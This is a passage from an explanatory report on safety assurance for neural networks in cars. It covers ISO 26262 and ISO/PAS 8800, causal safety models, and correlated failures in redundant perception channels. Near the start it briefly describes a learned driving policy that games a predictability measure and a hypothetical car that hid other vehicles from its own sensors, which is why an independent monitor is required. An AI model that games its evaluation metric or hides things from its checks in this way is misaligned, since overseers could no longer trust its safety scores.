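Engineers measure transferability by injecting faults, for example by cutting power to the main computer and timing the fallback. When the network fails to recognise the overturned lorry, there is no fault to detect, so the fallback never starts. A car could be rated T0 in every fault-injection test and still drive into the lorry.

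Predictability might not reveal the failure either. The car approaches the lorry at a steady speed in a straight line, its signals match its movements, and it is clearly going to carry on. Only the measure of typical motion could detect the problem, and only if the model of typical driving gives sensible outputs for a scene with an overturned lorry. Shinde and colleagues therefore require a rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, and acknowledge that both of their measures may degrade without warning outside their declared conditions.

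Shinde and colleagues offer no data from any vehicle, describe their formula as illustrative, and leave the thresholds to future calibration. Even if no standards body adopts their proposal, developers of learned policies should heed its warning against rewarding a policy during training for scoring well on predictability and then presenting the same scores as evidence of safety. The policy may only have learned to satisfy the measure, much as the hypothetical car learned to hide other vehicles from its own sensors. The proposal therefore requires an independent monitor to judge how the car actually drives.

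## What replaces the specification when behaviour is learned from data?

The example car's safety goal was to brake in time to avoid hitting an obstacle in its lane. As engineers refine such a goal into requirements down the V-model, they link each one to the level above, so a reviewer can trace in either direction between a hazard and the code that addresses it.

Checking a system against its specification works only if the requirements are complete at every level. Salay and colleagues credit that observation to Spanfelner and co-authors, who assessed ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems in 2012, and add that aerospace engineers rely on the same assumption. A learned policy doesn't meet this condition. Engineers can write the top-level requirement "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard. They can also specify the training data, such as a set number of pictures of pedestrians at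 night, and check that they have it. But nobody specifies the right output for every possible image, so the training set has to stand in for that specification.

A training set is a poor substitute for a specification because, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a specification covers cases that nobody has listed. The rule "brake for any solid object more than 20 cm high" applies to overturned lorries, fallen trees and sofas, whether or not the engineer thought of them, but a million labelled pictures give the right answer only for those pictures. Training doesn't count as verification either. The training procedure fits the network to the pictures, so good performance on them shows only that the procedure worked.

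### Can anyone specify a pedestrian?

It is hard to write a complete description of a pedestrian. If engineers define one as an upright figure with two legs, between certain heights, they leave out a wheelchair user, a child crouching to pick up a ball and someone carrying a mattress. Salay and colleagues cite psychological evidence that rules only partly define such human categories, and that people also need examples. They infer that functions that depend on these categories may require machine learning. Car makers therefore use learning for the functions that are hardest to specify completely.

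The braking goal mentions only obstacles, which can be described physically as a "solid object more than 20 cm high", but specifying them for a camera is as hard as specifying a pedestrian. A camera does not measure solidity, so someone would still have to specify which patterns of pixels show a solid object and which show steam, a shadow or a drifting plastic sheet.

### How much of the software standard carried over

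In 2017, Salay and colleagues examined which software techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 would work on a neural network. Of the 75 techniques, 34 apply to single units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects them. The researchers assessed only the 34 because they assumed that developers would use learning only inside units.

About 40% of the unit-level techniques, or roughly 14, did not apply at all. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning in a network. The other 20 or so either applied directly or needed adapting. Most of those that applied directly, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, treat the unit as a black box. Fault injection also applied directly, because an engineer can break a network's connections or change its weights at random. A walk-through, in which reviewers read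 the code together, needs adapting because they can't read a network.

Salay and colleagues found that many of the techniques that carried over were among those the standard recommends most strongly, but mostly at the lower ASILs. They suggested that ISO rewrite the requirements in terms of intent. For example, the rule about variable names exists to help people spot mistakes, so the standard could instead ask for any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer.

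Salay and Czarnecki extended the audit a year later, this time counting 83 methods, again with 34 at unit level. They asked what would remain of verification and testing if developers lacked a specification, or if nobody could interpret the implementation. For each ASIL *a* they calculated a score:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use method *m* and 0 if they cannot. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. Averaged over the four ASILs, the scores were:

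| | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The example car's network has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation. Counting only the methods that work without either, no more than 26% of verification remains, by weight, and about half of testing. This matters because an ASIL for software depends on the rigour of the work, and much of that work is impossible for a network.

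### The argument over end-to-end learning

Salay and colleagues advised ISO not to encourage end-to-end learning and to allow machine learning only inside components. Their main reason was that an end-to-end network has no stable units to verify, since retraining can change its internal structure. ISO 26262 deals with complexity by keeping components small and single-purpose, so that an assessor can understand them one at a time and then reason about the combination.

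They also pointed to research showing that end-to-end training sometimes needs exponentially more data than a system with a programmed architecture. As a simplified example, suppose a driving task has three stages and each must cope with 100 different cases. Training the stages separately requires examples of 300 cases, but training them together may require examples of a million combinations if the stages interact in every possible way.

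The argument for end-to-end learning is that it can perform better. The parts of a modular car can use only the information that the interfaces between them carry. If the perception module reports a list of cars, pedestrians and cyclists, the planner gets no information about a lorry that the module didn't classify as any of these, however obvious it was in the image. An end-to-end network can use anything in the image that helps it drive, and training adjusts every layer to improve the final action. The argument is stronger if Spanfelner and co-authors were right that engineers can't fully define "pedestrian", because then they can't fully define an interface that reports pedestrians.

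Both sides can be right, since one is discussing how well the car drives and the other what an assessor can check. A modular car that drops the lorry from its list at least leaves a list that someone can inspect. The audit's fairly encouraging result also applies only to modular cars, because the audit assumed that programmers had written the architecture.

ISO did not adopt the proposed restriction when it wrote ISO/PAS 8800, its 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles. In the introduction, ISO describes the document as not restricted to specific AI methods or vehicle functions. One annex covers how to identify software units in neural-network-based systems, so the committee evidently still wanted to work with such units.

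### Writing down part of the answer

If developers cannot write a complete specification, they can still write a partial one. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Developers can build such a rule into training, use it to filter the network's output, or check the trained model against it, in some cases by formal proof.

Rules of this type mostly help with false alarms. The height rule can remove a "pedestrian" that is really a lamp post, but it can't recover a pedestrian the network missed. It can also fail in unusual cases, such as by discarding a street performer on stilts. The rule also needs a component that outputs pedestrians and their heights. The example car's network outputs only steering and braking, so a partial specification for it would have to relate images directly to actions.

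Salay and colleagues also wanted the standard to require specifications for the training data, with *coverage* replacing completeness. Software testers can't run a program on every input, so they divide the inputs into classes and test some from each. A data specification written in the same way might require pictures of obstacles in every combination of weather, lighting and distance. As with the scenario lists used in hazard analysis, the result depends on whether someone thought of the right classes.

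### Burton's contract and causal model

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, turns partial specification into a formal condition, which he calls a safety contract:

for every input *i*: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A is a set of assumptions about the surroundings and the vehicle, M is the learned system, and G is a set of guarantees about its output. For a pedestrian detector, A might be that it is daylight, the lens is clean, and the pedestrian is within 60 metres and at least half visible. G might be that the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of any five consecutive images. Burton lists several kinds of guarantee: which objects the system must find, how accurately, how much disturbance it must tolerate, and whether its confidence scores match its accuracy, so that detections with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

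Nobody can prove the contract for every input of a realistic driving system, Burton argues, so he replaces it with a probability. Among inputs that meet the assumptions, the share for which the guarantees hold must reach an acceptance criterion. That share depends on how often each input occurs on the road, and Burton says that nobody can ever characterise this distribution perfectly. Developers therefore fall back on a measured failure rate:

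λ = failures among test inputs that meet A / all test inputs that meet A

The formula gives every test input the same weight, so the result depends on which inputs the developers choose. Suppose the example car's network misses every overturned lorry and nothing else. If ten out of 10,000 pictures of blocked lanes show overturned lorries, λ is 0.1%. If 1,000 of them do, λ is 10% for the same network, and if none do, it is zero. The true rate could be one in a million, or ten times that, depending on how often lorries overturn in front of the car. Burton therefore asks for test inputs that reflect the expected distribution.

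Because measurement alone is too weak, he adds a causal model. It starts with a *cause*, such as a gap in the training data or an unsuitable network architecture. The cause leaves the trained model with an *insufficiency*, such as a failure to generalise to overturned lorries. When a triggering condition in the world exposes the insufficiency, the trained model makes an *error*. If no later check catches the error, it can lead to an unsafe action. Developers can remove causes during design or stop errors during driving.

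Burton applies the model to pedestrian detection. These are four of the chains he sets out:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | None |
| Missed pedestrian | Poor robustness | Sensitivity to small changes in the image | Training on deliberately disturbed images | Robustness certificate |
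| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensors |
| False alarm | Poor generalisation | Distribution shift | None | Out-of-distribution detection |

This table is much more useful than the single FMEA entry "wrong output", because each row gives a team something to change and something to measure. The last row covers distribution shift, for which Burton lists nothing that developers can do at design time. That leaves a detector that must recognise unfamiliar input while the car is moving.

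Burton then sorts the evidence into four categories. Developers measure the failure rate, look for particular weaknesses in the model, measure what share of the remaining errors the run-time checks catch, and, if the case is still unconvincing, change the data, the model or the conditions of use. Each category supports the others, but the final step from these measurements to the claim of safety is still inductive. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible, and he expects that for many applications they will make it small enough only by restricting what the system has to do. His pedestrian example illustrates the reasoning but contains no measured values, so the model has yet to be shown to find real causes.

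### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

Burton wanted the coming standards to refer to a causal model, and ISO/PAS 8800 has one. In the introduction, ISO describes how developers use the model to derive safety requirements for the AI system and measures to reduce risk. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because applications of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. The document instead offers principles that each project can use to build its own assurance argument. Hazard analysis is still covered by ISO 26262 and SOTIF.

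*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by BSI, the British standards body, restates the main requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York.

Developers first define the *input space* in two ways. The semantic definition describes the world the car will drive in, in the format of an ODD. The syntactic definition describes the data that reach the network, such as image size and resolution. Both start fairly coarse. As developers learn which features of the surroundings affect the network's output, they add those features to the definition.

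Developers then derive the AI safety requirements. Each must trace either to something outside the AI system, such as a vehicle-level safety requirement or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. Developers must justify the claim that the refined requirements achieve the original ones. If the system doesn't fully meet a requirement, or meets it in only part of the input space, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the wider system.

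Data have their own life cycle, from requirements and design through collection and verification to maintenance. Developers have to analyse how gaps in a data set could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and link each data requirement to the safety requirement it serves. This restores some of the traceability that ISO 26262 expects, because a reviewer can trace a hazard to a set of images when it can't be traced to a line of code.

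### One requirement, from the road to the test

Hawkins follows a component that finds traffic signs in camera images. One strand of the example concerns missed stop signs:

| Level | Requirement or result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Component | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| Network performance | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
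| Network robustness | The same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign |
| Data | Samples of every viable combination of those features |
| Test result for haze | The score stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 |

The steps are easy to follow, and each gives the next team something concrete to build or check, but some meaning is lost between the first step and the last.

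The first loss is that a 95% detection rate does not limit how the misses are distributed. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in about 5.8 seconds, during which a camera running at an assumed 30 frames a second records about 173 frames. If the network misses the sign in 5% of those frames, scattered at random, the car will still stop. A network that detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none also has a 95% detection rate, but a car relying on it would drive through one stop sign in 20. A limit on successive misses, which Burton includes among his possible guarantees, would exclude this second network.

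*Mean average precision* is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how closely its boxes match the true outlines. Hawkins chose it to represent three safety requirements together: missed signs, false detections, and signs placed more than 1.2 metres from their true position. A good result on one requirement can therefore hide a weaker result on another, so Hawkins requires a separate justification that a score of 0.90 is high enough to satisfy all three.

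The data requirement is hard to meet. The listed features have four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 cells across the 43 classes of sign. The example has about 52,000 images. Some combinations are not viable, but many of the remaining cells would still hold one image or none.

In the example, the car is for British roads but the images came from Germany. The team removed signs that don't apply in Britain, which made the data relevant but didn't add the British signs that Germany lacks. Too few images showed heavy rain. The team filled gaps with artificial samples, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and inspected a random selection. The evidence for those conditions therefore depends on how realistic the artificial weather is.

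For the final test, people who had not developed the network assembled a separate data set, with extra images at the extremes of the listed ranges and some difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. They then increased artificial haze until the score dropped below 0.90, which happened once the haze level passed 0.5. That level is a setting in image-processing software, so someone still has to work out what it means in metres of visibility. If real fog can be thicker than this, the network fails part of its robustness requirement and the developers must report it. Hawkins suggests that the vehicle's engineers might then allow the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

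### What happens outside the input space

Burton's contract shows that these requirements do not constrain the network's behaviour on inputs that the developers left out. It requires the guarantees to hold only if the assumptions hold. When the assumptions are false, the network satisfies the contract whatever it does, even if it accelerates the car towards a wall. The measured failure rate also excludes such inputs from both its numerator and its denominator.

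Developers can try to avoid this by broadening the assumptions, but they may then have requirements they haven't tested. If A covers only upright vehicles, the overturned lorry is outside the contract, which therefore permits any response to it. If A covers everything on a dry street in daylight, the network must brake for the lorry, but a test set without overturned lorries contains no direct evidence that it will.

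A conventional program can also fail badly on inputs that its specification excludes, but a programmer can add an instruction that covers all such inputs, such as "if the reading is outside the expected range, stop the car". Hawkins's example includes this kind of check. Before an image reaches the network, ordinary image processing can reject it if it is too dark or noisy, or if the camera is damaged, and the wider system can then go into a safe state.

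Input checks can enforce a limit on what the car does when an input fails them, without any knowledge of how the network would have responded. They can cover any property that a simple program can measure, such as sharpness or brightness. But a sharp, well-lit picture of an overturned lorry passes all of these checks, so they don't limit how the car responds to it.

The duty to report weaknesses has the same limit. It covers fog, which someone listed and tested, but not a feature that nobody listed. After a failure reveals such a feature, developers can add it and collect more data, so the input space grows over the life of the product. This also adds work, since one extra feature with three levels would triple the sign detector's combinations from 1,728 to 5,184.

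A network may still respond well to inputs its developers left out, and varied training data may well make this more likely. But that does not bound the network's behaviour, and the data requirements give no figure for how likely a good response is. ISO does treat unfamiliar input as part of the problem. An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has separate headings for out-of-distribution data and distribution shift, in an annex that offers guidance but sets no requirements.

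### The third edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition of the software part is still in force. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) records that ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2024. A third edition is being developed, but by mid-2026 it had not reached formal enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote on a draft. *Road vehicles*, the page for the new Part 6 from the German standards institute DIN, lists it as a working draft begun in October 2024. Other parts had reached a second working draft, and ISO closed comments on Part 8 in March 2026.

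*Automotive Standards Update* (2026), by the training consultancy Omnex, gives a timetable as of July 2026: a second draft in late 2026, the enquiry draft in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. Part 6 had attracted about 300 comments, more than any other part. Omnex says the committees still need to address the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift in neural networks, and how to measure whether a set of scenarios is complete.

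Little public information is available about the new text on machine learning. The certification company UL Solutions forecast in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning, extend an annex to cover the configuration of learned models, add guidelines for handling training data, and align with ISO/PAS 8800. UL expected publication in 2027, but the schedule has since slipped, and the content may also have changed.

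The basic division of topics between the standards seems likely to stay. The working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* still excludes nominal performance from its scope, which would leave functional insufficiencies to SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800.

In February, ISO (2026) listed proposals for a two-part successor to that second document, with definitions in one part and general requirements in the other. It has since registered the first part as a project for a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*. Work on a separate technical report about ways of measuring AI safety in vehicles began in June 2026, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Cars designed in the meantime may never have to meet the new edition of ISO 26262, because its draft scope exempts systems already under development when it is published.

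## Do redundant neural networks fail independently?

Engineers who can't make one component reliable enough often install two. The airbag has paired accelerometers for this reason, and Salay and colleagues wanted the same redundancy for learned components. If the example car had a second network that could also apply the brakes, it would hit the overturned lorry only if both networks missed it. The safety gained from the second network depends mostly on how often both networks miss the same things.

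### How one ASIL D becomes two ASIL Bs

Under ISO 26262, ASIL decomposition lets designers develop redundant elements to lower safety grades. If two networks are each required to brake in time for an obstacle, and either can do so alone, the designers may split the ASIL D requirement into two requirements, each graded ASIL B(D). The letter in brackets records the original grade, which still governs some of the work, such as integrating the two elements. An ASIL D requirement can also be split into C(D) and A(D), or into D(D) and QM(D), where the D(D) element carries the whole safety requirement. The lower grade appeals to developers of neural networks because they can't carry out much of what the standard recommends at ASIL D.

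The designers may split the requirement only if the two elements are sufficiently independent, and they have to support that claim with an analysis of dependent failures. In a *cascading failure*, one element's failure causes the other to fail, for example when a faulty computer floods a shared data link and blocks the other computer's messages. In a *common-cause failure*, a single event or flaw causes both to fail, such as the loss of a shared power supply or a bug in the compiler that built both programs. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, suggest seeking independence between learned components by giving each one different inputs, or else a different model, training data and development team.

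Decomposition also requires each element to satisfy the original requirement by itself, a condition that is harder for a learned component to meet. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They considered separate channels based on camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each channel occasionally misses an object, so none fully meets the requirement alone. Werling and colleagues conclude that each channel must keep the original ASIL, even though the redundancy protects the car from an error in any one channel. Morikawa and Matsubara likewise expect that developers may have to protect each redundant component against systematic failures at the original ASIL.

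ASIL decomposition doesn't give developers a failure rate for two redundant channels, because an ASIL doesn't specify one for software. They have to calculate it from how often each channel fails and how often both fail together.

### What correlation does to the arithmetic

Suppose each channel misses one blocked lane in 10,000, so *p* = 0.0001. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels miss the same blocked lane is *p* × *p*, or one in 100 million. The second channel then makes a miss 10,000 times less likely, and the developers only have to show that each channel reaches one in 10,000, which takes far less testing than showing one in 100 million directly.

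Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, work out what happens when the misses are not independent. They use the correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the channels always fail together. For two channels with the same failure probability, its definition is:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p). Since *p* is tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so:

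P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Dividing by *p* gives the probability that one channel fails when the other already has, which is about ρ + p. For reliable channels, ρ is therefore roughly the share of one channel's failures that the other channel also suffers. With *p* at one in 10,000, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
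| 0.01 | About 1 in 990,000 | 99 times |
| 0.6 | About 1 in 16,700 | 1.7 times |

A correlation of 0.01 removes 99% of the benefit here, though most fields would consider it negligible. To keep most of the benefit, the developers need a correlation no larger than about *p* itself, which is 0.0001 in this example. This limit gets stricter as the channels improve, because *p* shrinks.

The formula covers only missed obstacles. If either network can trigger braking on its own, a false alarm from either one makes the car brake unnecessarily, so false alarms nearly double. If the car brakes only when both networks detect an obstacle, false alarms become rare but missed obstacles nearly double. When three channels are feasible, designers often use a majority vote, because an error in one channel then can't cause a false alarm or a missed obstacle by itself.

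Werling and colleagues give an illustrative example in which three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, a majority vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Developers who tested the whole system instead would need around 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Assuming independence therefore makes the test a hundred times smaller, which is why the assumption is tempting.

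### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers hoped for the same independence long before neural networks became common. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to one specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote on their outputs hides any single program's mistake. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus describe the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who did not communicate, each wrote a program to decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was run on a million random ones. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in difficult geometry, accounted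 for most of the shared failures.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 cases. In the million-case test, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The gap was much wider among the Pascal programs alone, where two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 2.7. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size: they used the circle that passes through all three points. This gave wrong answers for some triangles because they also fit inside a smaller circle.

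Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none exceeded 419, whereas the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Voting had therefore removed the mistakes that only one program made, but it had almost no effect on the shared one.

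Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains the theory behind such results, which Eckhardt and Lee developed for software in the 1980s. Let *a(x)* be the probability that channel A fails in situation *x*, and *b(x)* the same for channel B. Even if nothing else connects the channels:

P(both fail) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. For example, suppose 1% of blocked lanes are hard, each channel misses one in 100 of those, and neither ever misses an easy one. Each channel then misses one blocked lane in 10,000. Both miss the same lane in one of every 10,000 hard lanes, which is one blocked lane in a million, or a hundred times the rate that independence predicts. This is the ρ = 0.01 row of the table. The channels in this example share no wires, code or data, and their failures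 are correlated only because the same lanes are hard for both.

According to Ghanem, Littlewood and Miller showed that forcing teams to use different methods can in principle make joint failures rarer than if the failures were independent, since cases that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. However, Ghanem also reports that Goel and co-authors recently measured how often large AI models agree on mistakes, after allowing for chance, and found that errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. These were language models, not driving networks, but developers of driving networks could easily create the same conditions. Two suppliers with separate offices and managers may still train on the same public driving data or start from the same pretrained image network, and an assessor who checked only the organisation charts would miss this.

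### Experiments with pairs of small networks

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tested voting between two differently structured networks that classified images of handwritten digits. One was wrong on 1.60% of 10,000 test images and the other on 0.42%. If the errors had been independent, both networks would probably have been wrong on the same image once at most. They gave the same wrong answer on 19 images. Requiring the networks to agree therefore caught most of the weaker network's errors but missed almost half of the stronger network's.

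Gottschalk and colleagues looked for ways to make networks less alike. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks in a pair shared the same training images, architecture and method of setting the initial weights, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

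| Training images | Error correlation, letters | Error correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Using different architectures or initial weights had almost no effect on the correlation between two networks' errors. Using separate training images lowered the correlation, though the networks in those pairs were also slightly less accurate. Even when two networks shared none of these, one misread about 62% of the letters that the other had misread, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent.

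The networks' errors were most strongly correlated when the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups according to how uncertain the pair was. In the most confident group the correlation was 0.99 to 1.0, so when one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. Some of those images may have been mislabelled. In the least confident group the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45, which was still high enough for statistical tests to reject independence.

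They then trained networks to disagree by adding a loss term that penalises a network for giving a high probability to its partner's wrong answer. With a small weight on this term, the correlation for letters fell to about 0.5 and the pair's joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. Larger weights reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks made more of their mistakes separately because they made many more mistakes overall, with average accuracy falling from 91% to about 72%.

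Adding more networks also did little to improve accuracy. When ordinary networks read letters, a single network was right on 91% of the images, and at least three out of five were right on 92%. If the five had failed independently, that figure would have been 96%.

Changing the networks' inputs produced the largest reduction in correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25. At least three of the five were right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for independent networks. Training them to disagree brought no further improvement. The result suggests that developers should prioritise different sensors over different architectures, but a correlation of 0.25 is still thousands of times too high for the driving example.

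These were toy problems, so 0.6 and 0.25 are not suitable values for calculations about a real car. The networks were wrong on roughly a tenth to a third of the images, and errors that common may not overlap in the same way as errors that occur once in 10,000 scenes. The networks also processed each image only once, whereas a car's perception system receives many successive frames of an obstacle and can recover from a brief miss. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not apply directly to sensors as physically different as camera, lidar and radar. But the experiments show that training networks separately does not automatically make them independent, so developers who rely on independence need evidence for it.

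### Why a low correlation is expensive to prove

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data it would take to measure whether redundant neural networks fail independently. The amount is large enough to cancel most of the advantage of redundancy.

Suppose the developers want joint failures to be as rare as one in 100 million and each channel fails once in 10,000. They have to show that ρ is no larger than about 0.0001. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from *N* observations has a standard error of about 1/√N. To rule out larger values with 95% confidence, they need:

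N ≈ 2.7 / (0.0001)² = 270 million observations

Testing the whole system for joint failures, ignoring the channels, would have required about 300 million observations with no joint failures, which is practically the same number as the other test required.

This is because, to show that channel B fails in at most one of every 10,000 failures of channel A, the developers need to see about 30,000 failures of channel A without channel B failing. Each failure of channel A takes about 10,000 blocked lanes to find, so by this rougher calculation they again need about 300 million blocked lanes.

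Comparing the channels with each other is an easy way to find some errors. If one reports an obstacle and the other reports a clear road, at least one is wrong, and an engineer can look at the recording. But when both miss an obstacle, both report a clear road, so the comparison can't reveal the shared errors that determine how correlated the channels' failures are.

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated how much redundancy would reduce the testing needed to show that a perception system is safer than a human. Their most favourable estimate without redundancy was 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce that to about 52 million, which a large company could conceivably manage. If the correlation between the channels were 0.01, the test would need about 37 billion images, and someone would first have to show that the correlation was that low.

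Because measuring independence is so expensive, developers who want credit for it have to base their case on how the channels work. Mobileye has made the best-known argument of this kind.

### Mobileye's two channels

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the Israeli driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, set a target that perception errors should cause at most one accident that is the car's fault per billion hours of driving. Road testing alone could hardly demonstrate this, so the paper proposed three subsystems, engineered separately and based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

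The paper distinguishes a *miss*, when a subsystem treats a dangerous situation as safe, from a *ghost*, when it treats a safe situation as dangerous. It does not assume full independence. Two subsystems are "one side c-approximate independent" if:

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

When *c* is 1, shared errors are no more common than independence predicts, and a larger *c* allows for some dependence. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two subsystems err in the same way. There are three possible pairs and two types of error, so if each subsystem makes each type with probability at most *p*, the system errs with probability at most 6cp². The paper concludes that about 100,000 examples are enough to test each subsystem, instead of the billion needed to test the whole system.

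There is a physical reason to expect a small *c*. Radar works well in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can cause errors, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but the paper argues that it makes the camera miss real objects and the lidar report ghosts, because the lidar's light bounces off droplets. Since misses and ghosts go into separate votes, one bad condition need not produce two errors of the same type. The paper adds that lidar ghosts would make the car slow down in fog, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do less harm.

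This is a better argument than "different sensors fail differently", because it identifies the errors that must not coincide. But it works only if those errors are almost independent. If *p* is one in 100,000, the bound of 6cp² meets the target only when *c* is below about 1.7. Since *c* is roughly 1 + ρ/p, where ρ is the correlation, ρ has to stay below about 0.000007. Fog can hide real objects from the lidar as well as the camera, because droplets also weaken the light that returns from solid objects, and it would need to hide only a few from both sensors to exceed that limit.

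Mobileye later reduced the design to two channels, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar, which it calls True Redundancy. Each channel builds a complete model of the surroundings, whereas many developers combine all their sensors into one model. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two test fleets, one that drives on cameras alone and one with no cameras. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that validating a channel takes tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensors early.

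*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) gives Intel's version of the arithmetic. If each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times the goal of 10 million. A fleet of 100 cars could test one channel to the 10,000-hour level in a few months. If we treat each hour as one trial, as this calculation does, the correlation formula predicts that at ρ = 0.01 both channels fail together once in about 990,000 hours, which misses the goal by about a factor of ten. To meet the goal, the correlation would have to be below about 0.0009.

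Weast is also relaxed about false alarms, arguing that needless braking causes no crash if the drivers behind keep a safe distance. Many drivers don't, so needless braking remains a hazard.

*Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, a 2018 Ars Technica article, quotes Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly. However, he found it hard to believe that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as its argument requires. He said someone would have to demonstrate that independence in practice, and that Mobileye was almost certainly making false assumptions without noticing. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid added in the same article that combining the channels requires its own software, which brings new ways to fail.

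In later explanations, Mobileye repeats the claim without providing the demonstration Koopman requested. Its account of its safety methodology puts the word "independence" in quotation marks and says that splitting the sensors by type increases it. Mobileye then multiplies the two channels' probabilities of missing an object to get the overall probability of a miss. Splitting the sensors very plausibly does increase independence, but the multiplication is valid only if the channels are completely or almost completely independent. The company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. Two such phones probably do crash independently because their software is different, but they can still fail together from a shared cause, such as losing signal in the same tunnel.

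Separate channels have advantages that don't depend on the multiplication. If mud covers the front camera, a car that can drive on radar and lidar alone can still drive, while one designed to need all its sensors may not be able to. Koopman objects to the size of the safety claim and the amount of testing the company proposes to skip. His argument is stronger on the evidence published so far, although the two channels' errors could still be nearly independent.

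### What is known about real driving sensors

BMW's engineers instead looked for the causes of dependence and included them in the calculation. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery. Late detection and long stopping distances therefore tend to occur together, and an analyst who treated them as independent would underestimate the risk.

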